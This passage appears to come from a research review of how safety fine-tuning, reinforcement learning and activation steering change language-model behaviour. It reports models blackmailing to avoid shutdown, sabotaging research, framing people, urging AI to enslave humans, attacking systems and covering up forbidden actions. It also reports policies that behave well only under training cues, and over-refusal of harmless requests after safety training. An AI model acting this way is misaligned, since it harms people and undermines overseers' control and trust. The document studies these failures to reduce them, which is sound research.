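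*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the suspicion by having a model rewrite its training data in its own words before fine-tuning. Most safety datasets for reasoning models contain text written by some other model. In this method, called distribution-grounded refinement, the model rewrites each chain of thought and each answer. The researchers keep the original wherever the rewrite is longer than 5,000 tokens or contains comments on the rewriting task, then fine-tune the model on the result as usual.

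Researchers fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a smaller model related to Huang and colleagues' main model, with three safety datasets. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks and gave safe answers 38.3% of the time on three safety tests.

| Safety data | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, rewritten data | Safe answers, original data | Safe answers, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
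| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

With DirectRefusal, rewriting recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy. A separate experiment with 600 DirectRefusal examples showed a larger effect, with accuracy rising from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were. The averages in the table are a better guide than these figures, because it is unclear which benchmark the figures refer to, and a companion experiment under seemingly the same conditions gave 16.4% with 600 unrewritten examples.

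Rewriting the training data also reduced some of the safety gains. On a jailbreak test, the share of safe answers after DirectRefusal training fell from 98.8% with the original data to 91.2% with the rewritten data, and on the 32-billion-parameter model it fell from 91.6% to 82.0%. Safety results also depend on the test used. The models trained on R1-ACT scored 98.4% on the three tests in the table but gave harmful answers to 40% of the BeaverTails questions.

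Xie and colleagues conclude that the safety tax grows with the distance between the safety data and the model's own way of writing. Part of their evidence is that the more safety examples they used, the less the model's answers to mathematics problems resembled its earlier answers, and the lower its accuracy. This correlation is weak support, because a model that stops solving problems will inevitably write different answers. The rewriting experiment is stronger evidence, but rewriting both brings the data closer to the model's style and replaces a stock text with many different ones. The gains were large for DirectRefusal, which uses a fixed thought, and for R1-ACT, whose chains of thought all follow the same three steps, but small for STAR-1. Greater variety may therefore have helped as much as a familiar style.

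Part of the safety tax may come from the model refusing mathematics problems, rather than from lost ability. The original model answered all the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, but after training on DirectRefusal it answered only about half. Xie and colleagues found that the trained model often used stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question", and they say this is why its mathematics answers had so few words in common with the original's.

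Producing refusals also took very little data. Ten DirectRefusal examples raised the share of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3%, and the other 990 added only about ten points. This fits what the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls the shallow alignment hypothesis, that some fine-tuning changes refusals more readily than a model's underlying knowledge and reasoning. The survey finds supporting evidence in selected models, but not enough to show that the hypothesis holds generally.

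Huang and colleagues described the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable, at least when safety training follows reasoning training, but one of Xie and colleagues' results counts against this. When they trained a LoRA addition on rewritten DirectRefusal data at a lower learning rate, the model gave safe answers 98.7% of the time. It averaged 59.2% on reasoning, slightly more than before safety training, so the tax as defined above was zero. Researchers still dispute whether some trade-off is mathematically unavoidable, but a large one clearly can be avoided.

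### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Fine-tuning on any subject can erase abilities a model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied whether the training method affects this forgetting. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, then retested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of versions with different settings for both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning.

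The reinforcement learning in this study was on-policy, meaning the model was trained on its own answers rather than on answers from another source. Training raised the probability of correct answers. The versions trained this way kept nearly all their earlier abilities as their accuracy on the new task rose. The SFT versions also improved on the new task, but as they did, they got substantially worse at other tasks, most of all mathematics.

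To find the reason, the researchers built a toy problem they could run hundreds of times. They trained a small neural network to recognize items of clothing and to sort handwritten digits into even and odd. The network answered the digit task by naming a digit, and any even digit, such as "0" or "8", counted as correct for a picture of a 4. The researchers then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing.

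Networks can do this task equally well with very different output probabilities. Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives each even digit a probability of 0.16 and each odd digit 0.04. After training, one network gives every even digit 0.196. Another gives "0" a probability of 0.94 and each other even digit 0.01. Both leave 0.004 for each odd digit, so both answer with an even digit, which counts as correct, 98% of the time. But the KL divergence from the original network is about 0.30 for the first and 1.95 for the second. SFT on labels that call every even digit "0" pushes the network toward the second solution. Reinforcement learning rewards all even digits equally, so it doesn't push the network toward "0", and the network ends up nearer the first solution.

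In the toy problem, a curve fitted to all the runs showed that this KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), although the researchers measured the divergence only on the digit task. No measure of how far the weights or activations had moved explained more than 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also checked whether reinforcement learning has some other advantage. For the digit task, they calculated the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the least divergence, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In the chemistry experiment, the source of the answers mattered more than the algorithm. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, sampled afresh during training, worked about as well as a full reinforcement-learning algorithm that also penalized wrong answers.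 Two methods that used answers from other models caused much more forgetting, even though one of them also penalized wrong answers.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same practical conclusion but doubt the explanation. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one task at a time, then tested them on the other tasks, further mathematics problems and two safety tests. The table shows the changes in percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

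| Training task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | RL: gain on the task | RL: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

SFT on general-knowledge questions lowered this model's performance on other tasks by 38.5 points, even though the data contained no refusals. The benchmarks differ from those in *Safety Tax*, so this drop is not directly comparable with the 30.9-point drop from DirectRefusal, but it shows that a model can get much worse at other tasks without any safety training. The likely cause in both cases is SFT on text from another source.

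Chen and colleagues also measured KL divergence from the original model on the new task, as Shenfeld and colleagues had. Across all models, methods and tasks, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27. Shenfeld and colleagues found an R² of 0.71 for language models (their 0.96 came from the toy network). The comparison is loose because they fitted a curve, while a correlation measures how well a straight line fits.

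Both studies found that reinforcement learning produces little divergence and little forgetting. Among models trained with SFT, however, greater divergence does not reliably go with more forgetting. For their two smallest models, Chen and colleagues compared SFT on answers from a larger model with SFT on answers that each model had written itself before training. In four of the six comparisons, the version with the greater divergence forgot less. The relationship is no more reliable across tasks. After reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles, the smallest Llama model had a divergence of 70.6 and had forgotten nothing. After SFT on its own answers to general-knowledge questions, its divergence was 39.3, but it had lost 34.6 points on other tasks.

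Differences in study design probably explain some of the disagreement. Shenfeld and colleagues worked mostly with one language model. Chen and colleagues pooled several models and tasks, with divergences ranging from below 1 to above 1,000, and estimated each divergence from just 100 examples. A developer can reasonably treat a large divergence as a warning when comparing training runs on the same model and task, but no single threshold would show that a model has kept its other abilities.

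Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that putting safety data in the model's own words once, before training, may not be enough. SFT on answers the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. The model forgot less when it wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, so that the answers kept up with the model as it changed. Distribution-grounded refinement rewrites the data only once, which may be why some of the tax remained when Xie and colleagues retrained all the weights.

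Neither study used safety as the training task, and reinforcement learning may work less well there. In a simplified simulation, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the desired behavior was far from anything the model already did. A model that almost never refuses also gives the algorithm few refusals to reward. *SAVeR²* deals with this by first using SFT to teach the model to reason about safety, then applying reinforcement learning on requests of moderate difficulty.

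### Better on new inputs, but less varied

A model can keep its old abilities and still fail to apply its new training to unfamiliar inputs. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of several answers. RLHF generalized better than SFT to inputs unlike the training data, but it made the models' outputs less varied.

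This finding is the main counterexample to the idea that every added stage of steering makes a model more brittle. RLHF normally comes after SFT, so here the more heavily steered model handled new inputs better. However, the comparison is between two steered models, so it doesn't show how either would compare with an unsteered one.

The loss of variety follows from the usual mathematics of RLHF, which Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training*, set out. Training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the base model. The ideal solution for a given prompt is

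steered probability of *y* ∝ p(*y*) × e^(β·r(*y*))

where p(*y*) is the base model's probability of answer *y*, r(*y*) is its reward, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. As with GeDi's strength setting, the exponent can turn a slight preference into near-exclusion. If the base model finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, training at β = 50 makes the better one 148 times as likely as the other.

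A reward for correctness alone treats all correct answers the same, so under this formula they keep their relative proportions. This helps explain how reinforcement learning can preserve so much in *RL's Razor* but reduce variety when a reward model ranks answers by taste. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes two kinds of variety, the spread of a model's next-word probabilities and the variety of its finished outputs, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently.

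In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) dispute that SFT generalizes poorly by nature. They blame the training prompts, in reply to Tianzhe Chu and colleagues (2025), who summed up their own experiments as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". One of Lin and Sang's two tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", and it solved 98% of similar puzzles. When they renamed the commands, for example to the numbers 1 to 4, it solved none.

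The researchers then showed the model the renamed commands but scored its answers as if the old ones still applied. It solved 93% of the puzzles. The model could still play Sokoban, but it ignored the part of the prompt that had never changed during training. To remedy this, they used four random words as commands in each training example and explained them in the prompt. Success on three unseen sets of commands rose from 0% to 84–92%, while success with the original commands fell from 98% to 91%. A version trained with reinforcement learning had a success rate of 55–76% on the unseen sets.

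On harder puzzles, with a larger grid and two boxes, success fell from 19% to 9% with varied commands. It reached 40% only when the examples also included step-by-step reasoning. A model trained with reinforcement learning had written that reasoning, so the best SFT recipe still depended on reinforcement learning. SFT was also sometimes compared against a weak baseline, since the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning solved only 43% of even the original puzzles. The study shows that SFT can generalize to new instructions when the training data encourages the model to use the instructions it is given, but results from two puzzle games cannot establish that the same holds for refusals.

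### Losing the ability to take another view

Training can also make it harder for users to steer a model through the prompt. Dierking and colleagues used questions about everyday decisions in which either of two actions is reasonable, depending on one's values. For example, one action might put the group first and the other personal choice. The questions covered six such contrasts, and for each one the researchers trained two copies of a model, one toward each side. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and tried two kinds of preference training, each on one model.

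After a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the SFT models chose the side that training rewarded on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they got worse at taking the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to. They also got worse at this on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. The same decline appeared with preference training, and it was larger when the penalty for moving away from the base model was weaker. The decline came later when the models answered in their own words instead of choosing between two options, and some could still argue for a view that they no longer picked as an option.

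A model might fail this test because it refuses to switch sides or because it can no longer tell which answer belongs to which side. To distinguish these causes, the researchers described one set of values and asked the model which action matched it. On most of the questions where a model failed to switch, it also failed to identify the matching action, so refusal accounted for only a small part of the loss.

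As in Sokoban, the models never had to read an instruction about which side to take during training, because the right side never changed. The experiment was deliberately one-sided, whereas companies train their models on many goals at once, so commercial models may lose much less. The loss would also be easy to miss, since standard benchmarks do not test whether a model can argue from values it was not trained to favor.

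The damage was reversible. Dierking and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama models that had almost completely lost the ability to switch, using matching questions about both sides. Success at matching and at switching rose from near zero to over 90%, though the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt may explain some of this recovery. When a prompt did not specify a side, the models still mostly chose the one they had first learned to favor, so restoring their flexibility did not require undoing the earlier training.

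## Does trained behavior carry over to situations the training did not cover?

A trained behavior sometimes carries over better to a new situation when the training examples do not resemble that situation. In experiments at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, training on thousands of examples resembling a safety test improved a model's score on that test but not its behavior in broader audits. Training on a much smaller set of conversations that looked nothing like the test improved both.

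### Training a model not to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies as agents in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns from a company's email that someone is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Researchers call such behavior misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers intended.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the misbehavior of the Claude 4 models mainly to a gap in their safety training. Nearly all of that training took place in chat, whereas the dilemmas had the model act through software tools. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers think this happened because the safety training had become partly tied to the character "Claude", and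 outside that character the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, probably including a good deal of science fiction.

They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Sonnet 4's pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so its pretraining data could not have included them.

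The researchers took the obvious approach of training on similar dilemmas. They had Claude generate scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option. For a second version, they generated the answers with added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, then removed the instructions before training. The AI still avoided the unethical option, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often.

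A third dataset contained only chats in which the user faces the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The model gives advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Average rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI resists | 30 million | 15% |
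| Similar dilemmas, AI resists and gives reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger that resembled the test. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers more kinds of misbehavior than the test. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior on that assessment. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it.

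Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the artificial dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

The advice data was effective because of the last step in preparing it, in which Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, barely better than with no training. The conversations were just as different from the test without this step, so that difference does not explain why the data worked.

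Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing it the action. The two datasets of similar dilemmas are the best evidence for this, because the AI makes the same choice in both. But the added instructions may also have changed the answers in other ways, such as by making them more deferential, so the reasons may not account for all of the improvement.

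### Documents and stories

The same researchers also tried to change what a model expects of AIs before it learns to chat. They trained a base model on documents written by language models, then gave it a small amount of general chat training. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, and others were fictional stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a large, carefully made set of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only blackmail, in models with little other safety training, so they can't be compared with those in the table.

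Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. The stories narrate an AI character's thoughts as well as its actions, and many show it setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. The researchers don't know whether these details matter or whether any stories about kind AIs would have the same effect.

The improvement also lasted through later reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model. Variety helped during that stage too. The model improved somewhat faster on the dilemmas when its chat-based safety training included descriptions of software tools and more complex instructions, even though the tools were never useful for the requests. This result may be relevant to the gap Gupta and colleagues found between refusing a request in chat and refusing to carry it out with tools.

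### Why alignment training can still generalize poorly

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which discusses the work of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

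The two accounts are compatible. *Teaching Claude Why* includes a clear case of poor generalization, in which training on 10,000 examples of good behavior in similar dilemmas lowered misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. The better recipes were found by trying many datasets and keeping those that did well on the dilemmas. This selection somewhat inflates their scores on the dilemmas, so the separate audits are more convincing evidence. A method can also generalize well and still leave substantial misbehavior, as when blackmail falls by more than two thirds but still occurs 19% of the time.

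The new methods have not solved the problem in practice either. Anthropic has used them in every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, yet Lindsey mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods would not stop a model from, for example, learning to exploit badly designed rewards. However, Lindsey's statement is a judgment rather than a measurement, and it is hard to know what rate "often" refers to.

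Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more favorable evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery, using several public benchmarks for each. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large, while largely preserving general ability. Researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems, so the result provides little evidence about failures nobody has thought to test for.

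### Same training, different policies

Generalization is hard to predict partly because different rules of behavior can fit the same training examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a "model spec", a developer's description of how its model should behave, and then fine-tuned the models. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents had described.

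Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built an extreme case. They used Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and easy multiple-choice science questions. Each question began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", which was the only difference between the two groups.

First, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach the model two policies, or rules of behavior. A character called Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. Each response starts with the name of the character whose policy the model is following. After training on 1,500 examples, the model responded as each character about half the time.

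They then applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers and ignoring the names. The model began answering as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. Under label B it fell from 40% to zero, because Alice refuses those questions. A developer who tested only with label A would have seen only the improvement. Training on label B had the opposite effect.

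A simplified model shows why. Let *wᵢ* be the probability that the model follows policy *i*, and *rᵢ* the average reward that policy earns on the training questions. Each policy has a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into the probabilities *wᵢ*. Training changes the scores at this rate:

change in score of policy *i* = *wᵢ* × (*rᵢ* − average reward)

Suppose Alice earns 0.6 under label A, Bob earns 0, and each has a probability of 0.5. The average reward is 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Alice's score keeps rising and Bob's keeps falling until Bob's probability is almost zero. Behavior under label B never affects these scores, because the formula contains only rewards from training.

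A third character, Carol, answers correctly under both labels. Under label A she receives the same reward as Alice, so the reward does not favor either of them. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts out more probable increases its lead. Whether the model ends up more like Carol or Alice would then depend on what it was like before reinforcement learning. This may be part of why documents and stories help, since they could make the better policy more probable from the start.

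The experiment included no Carol, so it could not test this. Training could only select among policies the model had already learned, and each of those failed somewhere. The result shows that a model can behave well in training while following a policy that leads it to behave differently elsewhere, but it does not show how often ordinary training leads to this.

Accuracy on the untrained questions also fell to zero when the researchers replaced the artificial labels with two different question collections, and when they used a model with 27 billion parameters. They did not combine all these changes in one realistic experiment. A model that can tell tests from real use would have a natural cue to behave differently in each.

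Retraining on recent data may not solve the problem either. In another version, the labels were years, and each policy answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. After training on questions from 2025, the model answered those, and after further training on questions from 2026, it answered those too. But its accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

### When a narrow change spreads too far

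Training can also change behavior far outside its intended range. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. On a small set of selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none of the original model's.

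The rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions that the researchers chose in advance, which is probably a better estimate of the effect's size. Even on the selected questions, most answers were normal. The effect also varied between models.

A control experiment used similar insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. The broad misalignment therefore came from something about giving insecure code to people who had not asked for it, rather than from the code itself.

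This looks like the reverse of Anthropic's result with the dilemmas. In both cases, training on similar actions had different effects depending on the reasons the examples stated or implied. A plausible explanation is that models learn from the examples what sort of character they are supposed to be, then act like that character elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues hoped to use this by describing Claude's character in enough detail that training on a few traits would bring out the rest. If this explanation is right, broad generalization is useful or dangerous depending on the character the examples suggest.

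### Side effects of ordinary fine-tuning

Few developers train models on deliberately harmful code, but ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues that harmless instruction data was enough to weaken them. To study such side effects more widely, Yoshida and colleagues collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The models' developers had not necessarily had safety in mind.

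The researchers gave 1,523 prompts in 13 categories, such as violence and cybercrime, to each fine-tuned model and its original version. Another language model scored each response from 1 to 5 for how fully it complied with a harmful request. The shift in a category is the fine-tuned model's average score minus the original's, so a positive shift means the model became less safe.

The same average can result from very different changes, however. A shift of +0.5 could mean that half the responses became one point more harmful, or that one in eight went from complete refusal, scored 1, to full compliance, scored 5. A model that has lost general ability may even look safer, because garbled answers are no use to someone planning a crime.

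Yoshida and colleagues mainly wanted a way to detect these shifts that takes fewer resources than running every safety test on every model. They trained small add-on modules that let a fine-tuned model generate reports on whether it had become safer or riskier in a given category. This worked to some extent even for fine-tuned models and categories that the modules had not seen in training, so the reports could help developers decide which models to test more thoroughly. The study gives stronger evidence for the claim that side effects can be detected than for the claim that fine-tuning usually makes models less safe.

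### The same spread from a steering vector

Activation steering can cause broad misalignment without changing a model's weights. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on Betley and colleagues' insecure code. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 coding requests, without the insecure answers, and averaged the differences between the two models' activations at each layer to get a steering vector for that layer. They then added these vectors to the original model at a strength of 3 while it responded to harmful requests unrelated to the training.

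The original model almost never gave answers that were both harmful and coherent. With the vectors added, it gave such answers in all 16 categories of harmful request. It did so more often overall than the fine-tuned model the vectors came from, and its answers contained less irrelevant code. Vectors made from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports had similar effects.

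The size of the effect depended heavily on the model, the layer and the steering strength. Harmful answers became more common as the researchers increased the strength, but less common again at high settings, where the text started to become incoherent. The measure counts only coherent answers, so this decline does not mean the models became safer.

These vectors came from a model that fine-tuning had already made misaligned. The experiment shows that a simple addition to the activations can reproduce much of that change, but not that steering toward something harmless, such as politeness, would do the same. Cao and colleagues also counted answers to harmful requests, whereas Betley and colleagues, in the original study, mostly asked innocent questions and found that their model behaved differently from one that simply complies with harmful requests. A vector that mainly weakens refusal could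 therefore score high on Cao and colleagues' tests without making the model express malicious views in response to innocent questions.

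## What else changes when a model's activations are steered?

Even steering vectors made for ordinary purposes, such as making explanations clearer or reducing flattery, have side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward about fifty behaviors, one at a time. On average, each vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviors, depending on the model.

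### Making and applying a steering vector

A common recipe is contrastive activation addition, which Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied to seven behaviors. One was sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The recipe starts with pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contain the same question, but one continues with a sycophantic answer and the other with an answer that holds its ground. The researcher runs the model on both and records the activations after one layer, at the position of the answer. In Llama 2 7B, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers for each text. The steering vector is the average difference between the two lists over all *N* pairs (900 for sycophancy):

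v = (1/N) × Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ is the list for the sycophantic text and h⁻ is the list for the other text. Both texts contain the same question, so most of what is specific to the question cancels out. Any other regular difference between the two kinds of answer remains, so if the sycophantic answers are also friendlier, the vector will partly represent friendliness.

Steering adds *v*, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations at every token of the model's answer. Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) on sycophantic texts and (1, 0) on the others. Then *v* is (2, 1), and an α of 0.5 turns activations of (1, 4) into (2, 4.5). A negative α steers away from sycophancy.

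How well steering works depends on the layer too. Raj tried every layer and found that steering worked best between a third and halfway through three of the models, but about two thirds of the way through Qwen2.5. Studies also scale their vectors differently, so a strength of 2 in one study isn't equivalent to a strength of 2 in another.

### When directions overlap

Let *u* be the direction for some other behavior, and let *u* and *v* both have length 1. On the simplest account, the dot product u · h (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results) measures how strongly the activations express that other behavior. After steering, it becomes

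u · (h + αv) = u · h + α(u · v)

The other behavior therefore shifts by α(u · v), although nobody meant to change it. Here u · v is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. On this account, steering leaves the other behavior unchanged only if the vectors are perpendicular.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, found a correlation of 0.87 between the vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for seeking power, so steering along one moves activations nearly as far along the other. Steering Llama 2 7B away from sycophancy lowered its sycophancy score from 85.0% to 46.0%, but also lowered its warmth score from 61.5% to 26.5%. Adding a warmth vector at the same time raised warmth only to 30.0%. When the researchers re-expressed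 the activations in coordinates that give each trait its own axis, the same combination raised warmth to 42–43% without increasing sycophancy. Overlap between the vectors therefore explains some of the lost warmth, though much of the loss remained.

Directions might overlap because some traits go together in the text a model learns from. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) suggest superposition as another reason. A list of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap. Their experiments did not test this hypothesis.

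Steering one trait may change another only slightly. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model to be nervous also made it more careless, but only 18% as much. Such side effects can still be hard to avoid. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the same two vectors can be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another, so steering at a different layer may just replace one side effect with another. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), forcing the vectors to be perpendicular reduced the overlap between personality traits but made steering much less effective.

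*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) reports that a Qwen model's accuracy on six benchmarks was lower the more steering shifted its activations toward directions other than the target, with correlations stronger than −0.9. But larger steering vectors would both increase this shift and lower accuracy, so the correlations alone do not show that the vectors' overlap with other directions reduced accuracy.

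### The cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues measured side effects directly, without assuming anything about directions. They listed 67 behaviors, from giving examples to detecting harmful intent, and made a steering vector for each one in two Gemma 3 models and one Qwen2.5 model. Each model answered 96 prompts four times at each of five strengths per vector, which gave about 128,000 answers per model. A larger model then scored every answer on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

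For each pair of behaviors, the researchers fitted a line showing how the score for one changed with the strength of steering toward the other. The slopes form a table they call the cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behavior and a column for each measured one. They used only strengths at which the text stayed fluent. They dropped the rows for steering vectors that failed to change the behavior they were meant to change, which left 52 rows for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen.

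Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect. Most were modest, with a median change of 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were large. Steering the smaller Gemma model toward clear explanations of policy raised its initiative score by 1.09 points. Steering with random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points. But the exact sizes depend on the judge. A second model ranked the answers it rechecked almost identically, but a human rater agreed well with the judge on only 4 of 15 behaviors.

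One pattern explains about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Some vectors make a model elaborate, so it takes more initiative and gives more examples and step-by-step help, while others make it terse. This pattern has the form

effect of steering *i* on behavior *j* ≈ aᵢ × bⱼ

where aᵢ is how far steering toward *i* makes the model elaborate, and bⱼ is how much the score for *j* rises when it does. The pattern does not simply reflect overlapping definitions of the behaviors, because in unsteered answers the leading pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance. About half of the significant side effects stayed largely the same when the researchers subtracted the pattern, including much of the effect on safety behaviors in the Gemma models. A developer who only checked whether steered answers had become wordier would miss these.

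### Why similar vectors can have different effects

Cosine similarity between a new vector and the vectors for behaviors one wants to protect is quick to compute, but it is a poor guide to side effects. It gives one value for each pair of vectors, while the effects can differ depending on which behavior is steered. In the smaller Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Of the pairs in which each behavior significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

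No similarity score can predict both effects in such a pair, because the score is the same whichever behavior is steered. For thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty, it therefore gives the same prediction in both directions.

Steering toward one behavior can strengthen a second, while steering toward the second weakens the first, because the vector that produces a behavior can differ from the activation pattern that reveals it. Suppose again that activations consist of two numbers, with a thoroughness vector of (1, 0) and an uncertainty vector of (0, 1). Suppose also that thoroughness corresponds to the first number minus half the second, and disclosed uncertainty to the second number plus half the first. Adding the thoroughness vector then raises disclosed uncertainty by 0.5, while adding the uncertainty vector lowers thoroughness by 0.5. Because the two vectors are perpendicular, their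 cosine similarity is 0, and anyone relying on it would have expected no side effect.

When Ong and colleagues predicted side effects for behaviors they had left out of the fitting, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance, and the best of several refined similarity scores explained 23%. Asymmetry cannot be the only reason the predictions were weak, since roughly three quarters or more of the mutual pairs had matching signs. Cosine similarity was also a weak predictor in Raj's 1,176 measurements on four models. Its correlation with the side effects was 0.29, but only 0.04 when Raj ignored the signs and compared sizes.

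Ong and colleagues found that a steering vector's similarity to the refusal vector did not reliably predict its effect on refusals. In a safety check, low similarity is therefore not reliable evidence that steering leaves refusals intact.

### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues also developed a forecast that allows for asymmetry. It needs only ordinary, unsteered answers, at most about 2,000 per model. For each behavior *j*, they fitted a probe rⱼ, a set of weights that estimates the judge's score from the activations four or five layers after the point where steering would occur. They then fitted a matrix *W* that predicts those later activations from the earlier ones. The forecast effect of steering toward *i* on behavior *j* is

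(W vᵢ) · rⱼ

*W* carries the steering vector forward through the layers, and the probe estimates the vector's effect there. Swapping *i* and *j* replaces both the vector and the probe, so the sign can change.

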